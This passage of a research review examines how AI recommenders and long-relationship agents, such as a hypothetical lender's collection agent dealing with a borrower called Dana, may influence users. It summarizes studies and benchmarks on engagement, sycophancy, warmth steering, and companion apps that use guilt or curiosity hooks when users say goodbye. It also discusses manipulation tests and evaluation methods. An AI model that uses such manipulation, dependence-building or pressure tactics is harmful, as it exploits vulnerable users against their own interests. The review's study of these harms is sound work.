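In each case, a company looking only at the early result would have chosen the version that was worse for users. According to Meta (2022), Instagram also found that it could send substantially fewer notifications without losing engagement. It had been choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them, which favors people who would have opened the app anyway, and it switched to choosing those most likely to cause a visit. A lender's agent that learned which reminders make a difference could likewise avoid sending reminders to many borrowers.

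These cases are a good argument for patience, but they are unusual. Most of the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted said that long-run effects seldom have the opposite sign from short-run ones, and that such reversals are overrepresented in published work because they are interesting. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have been the same as after two months. Two months may still be too short. When the music service Pandora varied its number of ads, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months. The long experiments are also not a fair sample, since teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large.

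Because long-term results take a long time to measure, companies look for early measures that predict them. One of the experts described how this can fail. A team finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification on day 7. The early measure rises, but it no longer predicts later use. A lender could make the same mistake if it noticed that borrowers who reply in the first week repay more over the year, and then rewarded its agent for getting replies.

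People in Facebook's holdout experiment received fewer interruptions but spent more time on Facebook, and a holdout can't show whether they wanted to spend that extra time there.

### When people use a product more than they want to

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) study how much use is unwanted, drawing on an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on each participant's phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experiment separated two things people often call addiction: habit formation, in which using a product now increases use later, and weak self-control, in which people plan to use it less and then don't.

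To measure habit, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these people were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so about a fifth of the reduction had lasted. To measure self-control, the researchers let another group set daily time limits that blocked an app once they reached them. The feature was optional, and 89% used it. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they could simply decide to stop.

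Allcott and colleagues combine these results with an economic model of how people choose, and estimate that participants would have spent 48 minutes (31%) less per day on social media with perfect self-control. Weak self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The participants answered a Facebook advertisement in a pandemic year, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits. But weighting the sample to resemble the US population makes the estimate larger. The harm was modest on average. Participants paid to cut back reported slightly better well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better. The estimated loss from overuse is about $20 billion a year across all American users, while estimates of the value of a single platform start at $50 billion, so people can benefit greatly from a product and still use it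 more than they would like.

Scoring a system over a longer period doesn't correct this kind of overuse and may reward it. If habits form as readily as they fade, some of the increase from a feature that raises use for three weeks will persist afterward, and a system scored over months will count it as a gain. *Digital Addiction* (2021), the original paper on the experiment, also found signs that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their weak self-control. They are therefore unlikely to quit early, when quitting would be easiest.

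### What people engage with and what they say they want

Time limits can show whether people want less of a product, but not whether they want different content. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the second question in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, using 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

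Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers were spread). But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it would have passed a test that measured time.

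Milli and colleagues then reordered the tweets shown to each person by what that person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own. Asking people what they want is therefore not a neutral remedy, although the reordering used only about twenty tweets.

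A later study suggests why engagement and stated wishes diverge. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 Americans said they held with the values expressed in posts on X (formerly Twitter). Posts from accounts they followed matched their values moderately well (a correlation of 0.30), but posts the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). Likes and reposts fitted people's values better than replies did, perhaps because people often reply to argue, yet X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This is a plausible but tentative explanation for the mismatch, since the study had usable records of only 149 people's own likes, reposts and replies. A collector agent rewarded for replies might similarly learn that Dana answers fastest when it questions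 whether her employer really cut her hours.

The two studies each compare what people want with what they get at one moment, so neither shows that the algorithm changed anyone. They also don't imply that stated wishes and long-term profit always conflict. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with seven platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual posts. Several had found that predicted survey answers correlated with people staying longer on the platform.

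### Reinforcement learning in deployed systems

In the cases so far, people looked at long-run results and then changed the product, but a system can also learn from delayed results directly. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook trained such a system to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. An earlier system had predicted how likely people were to click on a notification or interact because of it, so it missed effects that appeared later or that nobody could trace to one notification.

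The new system treats the notifications that Facebook could send a person as a sequence of decisions. The state describes the person and the next notification, and the only actions are to send it or drop it. The system earns reward when the person is active on Facebook and pays a penalty for each notification it sends. From past records it learns Q(send) and Q(drop), which estimate the total future reward after each action, with later rewards counting for less. It sends the notification if

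sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold,

where the sigmoid function converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented values, that one person is on Facebook constantly, with a Q(send) of 5.2 and a Q(drop) of 5.0, while another rarely visits and has values of 2.4 and 0.9. The formula gives 0.55 for the first person and 0.82 for the second. With a threshold of 0.7, only the second gets the notification, although the first might have been more likely to click.

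Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and "meaningful interactions" but give no figures. The system did no better than the old one at first, then outperformed it after retraining every day on the results of its own decisions. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of records at a time and raised daily, weekly and monthly activity.

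Before training, Horizon tests whether any feature of the state both depends on the system's actions and helps to predict its reward. If none does, planning ahead has no benefit. The test bears on the influence incentive because such a feature lies on a causal path from action to reward. If the feature records how often someone has opened Facebook lately, that path runs through the person's habits. Gauci and colleagues don't list the features, so their paper makes the incentive likely but doesn't prove it existed. They also didn't compare their system with a version that ignored later rewards, so the improvement may have come from comparing sending with not sending, or from the daily retraining, rather than from planning ahead.

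Public knowledge of such systems has grown slowly. In March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still called Horizon the clearest public account of what a working system contains. Three newer papers report live tests:

- *RecoMind* (2025) compared a policy that plans over a whole viewing session with one that looks a single step ahead, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. The planning policy raised the number of videos watched by 8.9% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.8%.
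- *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) trained a system on the long-run value of the relationship between each viewer and each creator. On a live-streaming service, with over 20 million people in the treatment group, revenue rose by 38.6%. On a short-video feed, weekly retention rose by 0.021%.
- *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) trained Pinterest's home feed on what people did after a recommendation. The company tested it on 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks.

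In these systems, "long-term" can mean a month or the rest of a session, much less than Dana's year. The live-streaming result is the closest to her situation because the system manages repeated dealings between two particular parties and is scored partly on money. A revenue gain of that size could come from viewers finding streamers they were happy to pay or from the system finding the viewers least able to stop paying, and revenue alone can't show which.

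### Whether recommenders change people on purpose

A recommender can change people even when its training doesn't reward it for doing so. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence of lasting change. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations and raised the share who followed conservative accounts from 8.0% to 11.7%. It had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

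Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that people went on following the accounts they had discovered through the algorithm, so they kept seeing similar posts. This may help explain why earlier experiments found no effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes. Those users had already spent years with the algorithm. A lender that withdrew its agent in month twelve and saw no change in borrowers could likewise be wrong to conclude that the agent had never affected them. To find out, it would need to compare them with a group that had never dealt with the agent.

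Gauthier and colleagues' result still doesn't show that the system changed people because doing so helped it meet its objective. Milli and colleagues report that Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, such as a reply or a two-minute pause. A system that promotes whatever gets a reaction now can shift opinions as a side effect, and the owner's choices may also matter. Allcott and colleagues report that a US verdict in March 2026 held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. That verdict concerns the companies' intentions, and people can design an addictive product without training any system to plan ahead.

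There is a strong argument that long-horizon training creates an incentive to change people, and recommenders trained on simulated users have learned to change them. There is little direct evidence of this with real users. A convincing test would randomly assign people to a system that plans months ahead or to one that doesn't, then show both groups the same items and compare their choices. *RecoMind* compared nearly the right systems, but it measured how much people watched, saved and otherwise responded to videos, not whether their preferences had changed. Google compared people's choices in the right way, but it varied the number of ads they saw, not how far ahead a system planned. No published study has yet combined both comparisons.

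The effects may also be small. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move well-being, polarization and similar measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. They add that a 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

### What an agent can do that a recommender cannot

A recommender chooses among items made by other people, so researchers can list the items and ask users about each one, as Milli and colleagues did. An auditor has no such list for an agent, because it writes its own messages and may send each one to only one person.

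The ability to talk can also help users. A feed has to infer what people want from their clicks, while an agent can ask Dana whether she would rather pay weekly or monthly and explain what each choice costs. Asking could close much of the gap between what people do and what they want. But the agent also learns from these conversations how Dana bargains. If a lender's agent learns that she stops asking for a better plan after two refusals, it can refuse twice to end the negotiation, whereas a recommender that learns she gives up after two disappointing articles can only try a different article.

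Whether a longer horizon protects Dana depends most on the agent's control over terms. Google showed fewer ads because people had learned to ignore them, and Facebook's quality checks benefited the company because people could gradually stop using it. Dana can ignore her lender too, but doing so may cost her a late fee or bring a lawsuit closer. By the earlier arithmetic, pressuring borrowers is profitable over a year when few can leave, so the lender has less reason than Google to hold back. It may still learn to send fewer messages if she stops reading them.

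The modest effects of feeds on people's attitudes are a poor guide to how much an agent could change Dana, because a feed competes with many more influences than an agent does. On the other hand, she probably thinks harder about a $200 payment than about the next video.

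## Studies of people who use an AI for weeks or months

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots for three or four weeks, mostly to find out whether people become dependent on the AI. "Dependent" often refers to three different things: using the AI frequently, feeling attached to it, and losing the ability to manage without it. One can occur without another. Someone may use a calculator every day and never miss it on vacation, feel close to a companion app that they open only on Sundays, or forget how to fill in a tax return because an accountant does it once a year.

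A person depends on an AI if their attachment makes it hard to give up, or if they have lost the ability to manage without it, even if they feel nothing for it. Frequent use alone isn't dependence. The trials measured use and attachment far better than lost ability, but lost ability may matter most to somebody in debt.

### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Written instructions to be friendly or formal would have been unreliable, because participants could have talked the chatbot out of its role. The researchers instead changed the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They did this with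 a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model toward one kind of behavior:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers found the vector using about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was warm, with jokes, claims of feelings or signs of personal interest in the user, and the other was formal and detached. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. The multiplier λ then set how warm or cold the chatbot was, from −1 for the coldest to 1 for the warmest, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the steered model hardly changed, while models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

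In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomized whether people discussed their personal lives or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the main trial's warm and cold doses on scales from 0 to 100.

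| Measure | Average difference, warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmth |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmth |
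| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only before and after |

The warm chatbots made a better first impression, but people gradually found them less engaging, while those who talked to cold chatbots came to like them more. Companies usually train chatbots on ratings of single conversations. Judging by these results, such ratings overstate how much people will enjoy a chatbot's warmth a month later.

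Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower for the warmest chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.3, not far from the peak. An agent rewarded for attachment would therefore do best with moderate warmth. That looks much like ordinary politeness, so an auditor who searched the agent's messages for declarations of affection would find little.

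### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play long after the pleasure has faded. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split by tracking whether each participant's liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell over the month, using sadness at the end of each week as the measure of wanting. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency.

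The 23% of participants who came to want the chatbot more but like it less is a smaller share than chance alone would produce. By the same figures, 68% came to want it more and 41% came to like it less, so about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomized groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in this group. When the warm chatbot also discussed people's personal lives and the cold one discussed policy, one more did for every 11.

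This analysis measures "wanting" with a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were finished. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness at the end of a pleasant month isn't craving. The trend also can't be projected over a year like Dana's, because an average increase of 1.9 points a week would take people across almost the whole 100-point scale.

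The researchers also measured behavior by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the month, and 44% chose to. The odds were twice as high as in a trial with only a single conversation, although the researchers had not randomized who joined which trial. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots but also fairly common with the coldest one, so the warm and cold groups did not differ overall.

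Using a friendlier chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health, loneliness or social connection. Their mood improved briefly after each conversation, but this improvement shrank over time.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed their personal lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Warmth added 2.7 points. Dana might therefore come to rely on even a cool, businesslike agent if it dealt with her rent and her overdue loan. But the difference between topics may be partly due to the reliance questions, which covered whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. A debate about government policy offers little advice to act on.

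In the randomized study, participants noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had no effect on how much they liked it and mostly none on attachment. A smaller study, *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. In it, 24 students talked to a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten days, and those who felt that the agent remembered them were more comfortable sharing personal matters the next time. However, students also felt better remembered if they had enjoyed earlier sessions, and they all had the same memory system, so the randomized study is stronger evidence about memory's effect. Neither study tested using memory to record what made a person pay, which is the use that matters most in debt collection.

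### Heavy use and its uncertain effects

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and whether the conversations were personal. An early version of the paper reported some differences between these groups, but the revised version reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

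The participants chose how much they used the chatbot, so that last result can't show that heavy use caused the harm. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, or a bad month may increase both loneliness and use. Other studies of voluntary use differ on the direction of the link. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people for seven days and found that those who sent more messages had a slightly larger fall in loneliness. According to 404 Media, a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated every quarter for a year, found that more chatbot use was weakly linked to more loneliness later, and more loneliness to more chatbot use later.

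Daily use also doesn't necessarily change people's social lives. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. However, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends, and those who most wanted company tended to see it that way. The trial is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion app, since the researchers chose the app for these participants.

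### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, which it defines as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning. In the longest of five experiments, the researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those in the AI groups had twelve conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that easy agreement could do harm.

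People in both the sycophantic and the neutral group still preferred to get advice from friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group (0.19 standard deviations). That group was also less satisfied with its real social interactions, averaging 5.51 points against 5.70 (0.20 standard deviations). Both effects are small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

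The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues link the lower satisfaction to how people compared other humans with the AI. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. The shift in where people wanted to get advice appeared early and then held steady, which gives no reason to expect a much larger shift after a year. However, people felt increasingly understood by the AI, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

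In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Competition between personal assistants may therefore not protect Dana, because she might pick the one that agrees she was right to leave the lender's letter unopened.

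Changes in how people feel about an AI don't always change what they do. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week test of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. This is closer to Dana's situation because the agent had a goal for the user. Participants trusted the empathetic version more, and it seemed to do slightly better on step counts, but the weekly changes did not differ significantly between versions. Eighteen people dropped out, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Similarly, a lender could find that a kinder agent earns Dana's trust but collects no more money from her.

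### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Some companion apps press users to stay when they try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, the model exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, the companions used guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or similar pressure in 37.4% of their replies to the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used these tactics.

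These figures cover only conversations in which the user said goodbye. In three other collections of chats, users did so in only 12–23% of conversations. If people on the five apps behave similarly, they would get such a reply in roughly 4–9% of their conversations. The audit also can't show what caused the replies. Companies that earn money from engagement have a motive to encourage them, but on several apps the researchers were talking to popular fictional characters, some of which may simply have clingy personalities.

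De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| A claim to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
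| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that it existed only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why participants stayed longer. Curiosity explained the extra time after the hint, while the other replies made some people angry enough to write back, but not to stay longer. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. In a second experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint raised curiosity but not enjoyment.

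People who read these exchanges in a later experiment were more inclined to quit an app that pleaded with them or claimed to grab their arm. The hint did not have this effect, even though they recognized it as manipulative. A company that scored its companion on a year of subscriptions might therefore drop the tactics that users resent but keep the hint, which holds them longest.

A lender's agent could use the same tactic. When Dana says she has to go, it could tell her that it has just noticed something about her account. The statement might be true, and another 80 seconds may be long enough to get her to name a payment date. But the tactic was tested in single conversations, and its effect was the same whether people had chatted for five minutes or fifteen. After twenty hints Dana might ignore them, as people learned to ignore poor ads on Google, unless the agent made sure that they sometimes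 led to a fee waiver.

### What logs from harmed users can establish

The trials recruited ordinary volunteers, so they provide little evidence about rare and severe harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. All the users showed signs of delusional thinking, and some believed they had discovered new physics or awakened a conscious machine. One of the 19 died by suicide.

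The researchers used a language model to label every message for features such as romantic interest or a claim that the chatbot was sentient, and they checked samples of the labels. After a message from the user or the chatbot that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after a message that didn't. The researchers accounted for each message's position in the conversation.

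Affectionate messages would still be linked to long conversations even if affection did not keep people talking, because a person who is already absorbed in a conversation is more likely both to write such messages and to continue for hours. Moore and colleagues accept that such topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. They also had no comparison group of unharmed users, whose long conversations might contain just as much affection. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with human judgment.

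Finding the cause would require randomly varying how affectionate the chatbot is. Kirk and colleagues did this with healthy volunteers and found the strongest attachment at moderate rather than maximum warmth. But their conversations had a set length, so they couldn't test whether affection prolongs them. It would also be hard to justify such a trial with people at risk of delusions.

The logs are still valuable because they document harm that a trial would probably miss. Suppose one user in 10,000 came to serious harm. A trial with 2,000 participants would have an 18% chance of including even one such person, while a service with 100 million users would have 10,000 of them.

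Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 Reddit entries by people who discussed addictive chatbot use. These people described neglecting other parts of their lives and returning to the chatbot after they had quit. Some were attached to a companion and others to role-play, but others endlessly sought information, so compulsive use doesn't always involve affection. The app can also make it harder to leave. In 2025, Character.AI's account-deletion dialogue warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared". We can't tell from Reddit posts how common any of this is, and critics cited by Shen and colleagues argue that there is too little evidence of real impairment to call it addiction.

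### Relying on an agent without liking it

Suppose that by month nine Dana asks her lender's agent about every budgeting decision, such as whether she can replace a tire, which bill can wait, or whether an extra shift would change her plan. She doesn't like the agent, but she asks because it knows her balance and the lender's rules, and because it has waived fees when she checked with it first.

| | What a researcher would find | What it would mean for Dana |
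|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Several conversations a week | Little by itself, since a debt needs attention |
| Attachment | No closeness, and no sadness when a call ends | She would happily leave, but she can't |
| Lost ability | She can't compare two plans or say which bill is most urgent | She can't tell when the agent's advice costs her money |

Dana would appear safe on a questionnaire about closeness. A question about reliance would show that she acts on the agent's advice, but people with good financial advisers do the same with theirs. She might even look like the people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, since she increasingly wants to talk to an agent she finds unpleasant. But she would be acting out of prudence rather than craving, because the agent controls her fees.

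None of these trials took the AI away and then tested how well people handled the same problems alone, so they provide almost no evidence on whether people lose the ability to do so. That loss could happen without any emotional bond. If the agent always tells Dana whether she can afford something and never shows her the calculation, she gets no practice in working it out. By the time the loan is repaid, she may know less about her own finances than when she fell behind.

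An agent might also leave Dana more capable than before if it went through each bill with her, explained the interest and let her try the next calculation herself. Some skills can be lost without harm. Most people can't calculate loan interest by hand, and they don't need to as long as they can recognize a bad offer and know where else to ask. But the lender's agent has little reason to preserve these abilities if borrowers who can't compare plans accept more expensive ones. Dana's own assistant also has little reason to help her become independent if she would cancel her subscription once she could manage alone.

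### What does not carry over to a borrower

The companion app users and the people in the chat logs had chosen to use an AI. The trial participants had volunteered for pay and would lose at most some of it if they dropped out. Dana did not choose her lender's agent and can't easily leave it, so her continued use doesn't show that she values it. The kinds of warnings or time limits that help people use social media less would do little for her.

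The chatbots in these studies also had no power over anyone's money, so they could become important to a person only through what they said. A lender's agent can make itself necessary by deciding who gets a concession and when, and making it less warm would not change that. The findings apply better to Dana's own assistant, because she chose it and can cancel it, although cancelling gets harder as she gives it more accounts and passwords.

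Attachment may be rarer in debt collection. Borrowers know that the agent is there to collect their money, and most don't want to chat with it about their day. But many people hide money troubles from friends and family, so Dana may discuss hers only with the agent. People in the sycophancy trial could still compare the AI's advice with what others told them, which Dana can't do if she has told nobody about the debt.

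The chatbots in the trials also did not adapt to what worked on each person. Kirk and colleagues found the level of warmth that produced the most attachment on average, but an average hides people who respond best to less warmth or none. An agent with a year of Dana's replies and payments could search for the level that worked best on her, and change it when it stopped working.

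## How such an agent could be evaluated

A test of a long-relationship agent should show whether the agent raises its score by influencing the user in ways the user would reject if they understood them. A plain reminder passes because, although it changes what Dana does and brings in money, few borrowers would object if they learned how it worked. The true warning sent at seven on payday fails if Dana would be angry to learn why the agent chose that hour. A transcript of either message doesn't show what she would have done without it, whether the agent gained from the difference, or what she would think of the method, so a tester has to find out all three.

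### What the developers' own rules ask for

Lenders often build agents on models whose developers have published rules for how they should behave. Evaluators can use these rules as a standard that the lender didn't write. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, reorganizes the company's rules around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By that standard, an agent that leaves Dana less able to compare two repayment plans has done badly, even if every message was true and polite.

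OpenAI had already added a section on emotional reliance in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language or behavior that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI placed it at the "root" level, so developers and users cannot override it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also put the user's benefit ahead of revenue and time on site. That helps Dana more with her own assistant than with the lender's agent, because collecting money is a legitimate instruction for a lender to give, and OpenAI lets developers direct their applications within its boundaries.

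Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection and rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses someone's judgment. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. The standard for reliance is close to the test above, since both depend on what the user would think if they knew all the facts. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and concedes that this sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". This makes testing considerably harder, because two careful people may disagree about whether an agent exploited a weakness, while anyone can check whether it called eight times in a week.

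The hard cases are also where published guidance helps least. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the October changes, objects that in many of the new examples several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do when considerations conflict, as they do in the payday warning. Dana's position is also unclear if the lender presents its agent as a negotiator, because people expect a negotiator to be honest with the other side but not to look after that side's interests.

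Rules also don't show how a model actually behaves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI has since built to measure how well its models follow the document. Those tests cover only the model, while Dana deals with a model combined with the lender's instructions, the lender's records of her and whatever system sets her terms.

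### Tests of manipulation in short conversations

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in 1,000 scenarios where a user needs advice, such as a future retiree choosing between savings products. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also scored the tested model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation tactics, including false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence, for a maximum total of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it was among the most capable models tested, so a more capable model is not necessarily more manipulative. Flattering feedback and vagueness were much more common than flat denial of a fact, which the judge never recorded in 13,000 conversations.

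The experiment most relevant to debt collection changed only the model's instructions. When Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a goal such as steering the user toward one option, keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent, its average score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When they told it to put the user's autonomy first, the same scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither instruction much changed how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. A lender could easily run the same comparison by telling its agent to maximize collections in one run and to help the borrower choose in the next.

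The total score is less trustworthy than these comparisons. One of the 15 tactics, "strategic sandbagging," was associated with more independent judgment in the simulated user, yet it adds to the total just as emotional blackmail does. GPT-4o also served as both user and judge, so a tactic it doesn't recognize could go unnoticed in both roles. The mix of tactics changed even within the four turns tested, with vagueness early on, invented facts in the middle, and dependence and emotional blackmail toward the end. Such a short test can't show what the same models would do in month nine.

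*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) studies a different danger, an agent that helps one person manipulate another. Half of its 110 prompts come from would-be manipulators, who ask for help with, say, keeping someone emotionally hooked, and half come from people being manipulated. A small model running as a local agent gave harmful help in 69% of the manipulators' cases. A general safety instruction lowered that only to 60%. A filter built for relationship harm removed every case that a judge model had counted as harmful, but the filter used that judge's scores to decide what to block, so this result alone is limited evidence that it works. A second judge model also found no harmful replies after filtering.

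The lender's agent can cause harm without a malicious user, because the lender's goal can take that role. Tan and colleagues' main idea still applies, since they argue that harm can build up through steps that each look ordinary, such as storing a sign of vulnerability, drafting a follow-up and scheduling the next contact. Those steps are fairly close to what a collections log records. However, even their 40 longer cases are short staged conversations that aren't spread over months.

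Three people also labeled 60 of the replies. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, was 0.90 on whether the model had refused but only 0.49 on whether it had done harm. If people disagree this much about harm when the requests to manipulate somebody are explicit, they will disagree at least as much about whether the hour of a text message is harmful. A test for Dana's agent should therefore rely as far as possible on comparisons between accounts, with human or automated ratings of single messages as a supplement.

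A version of their filter that had no information about who was asking blocked a reply to someone who wanted to know whether a chat partner's isolating remarks were manipulative, because the reply discussed the same tactics. A lender could easily repeat this mistake. If Dana asked her assistant whether the lender was pressuring her, a filter that blocks replies based on their subject would block the honest answer.

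### Reading priorities from behavior

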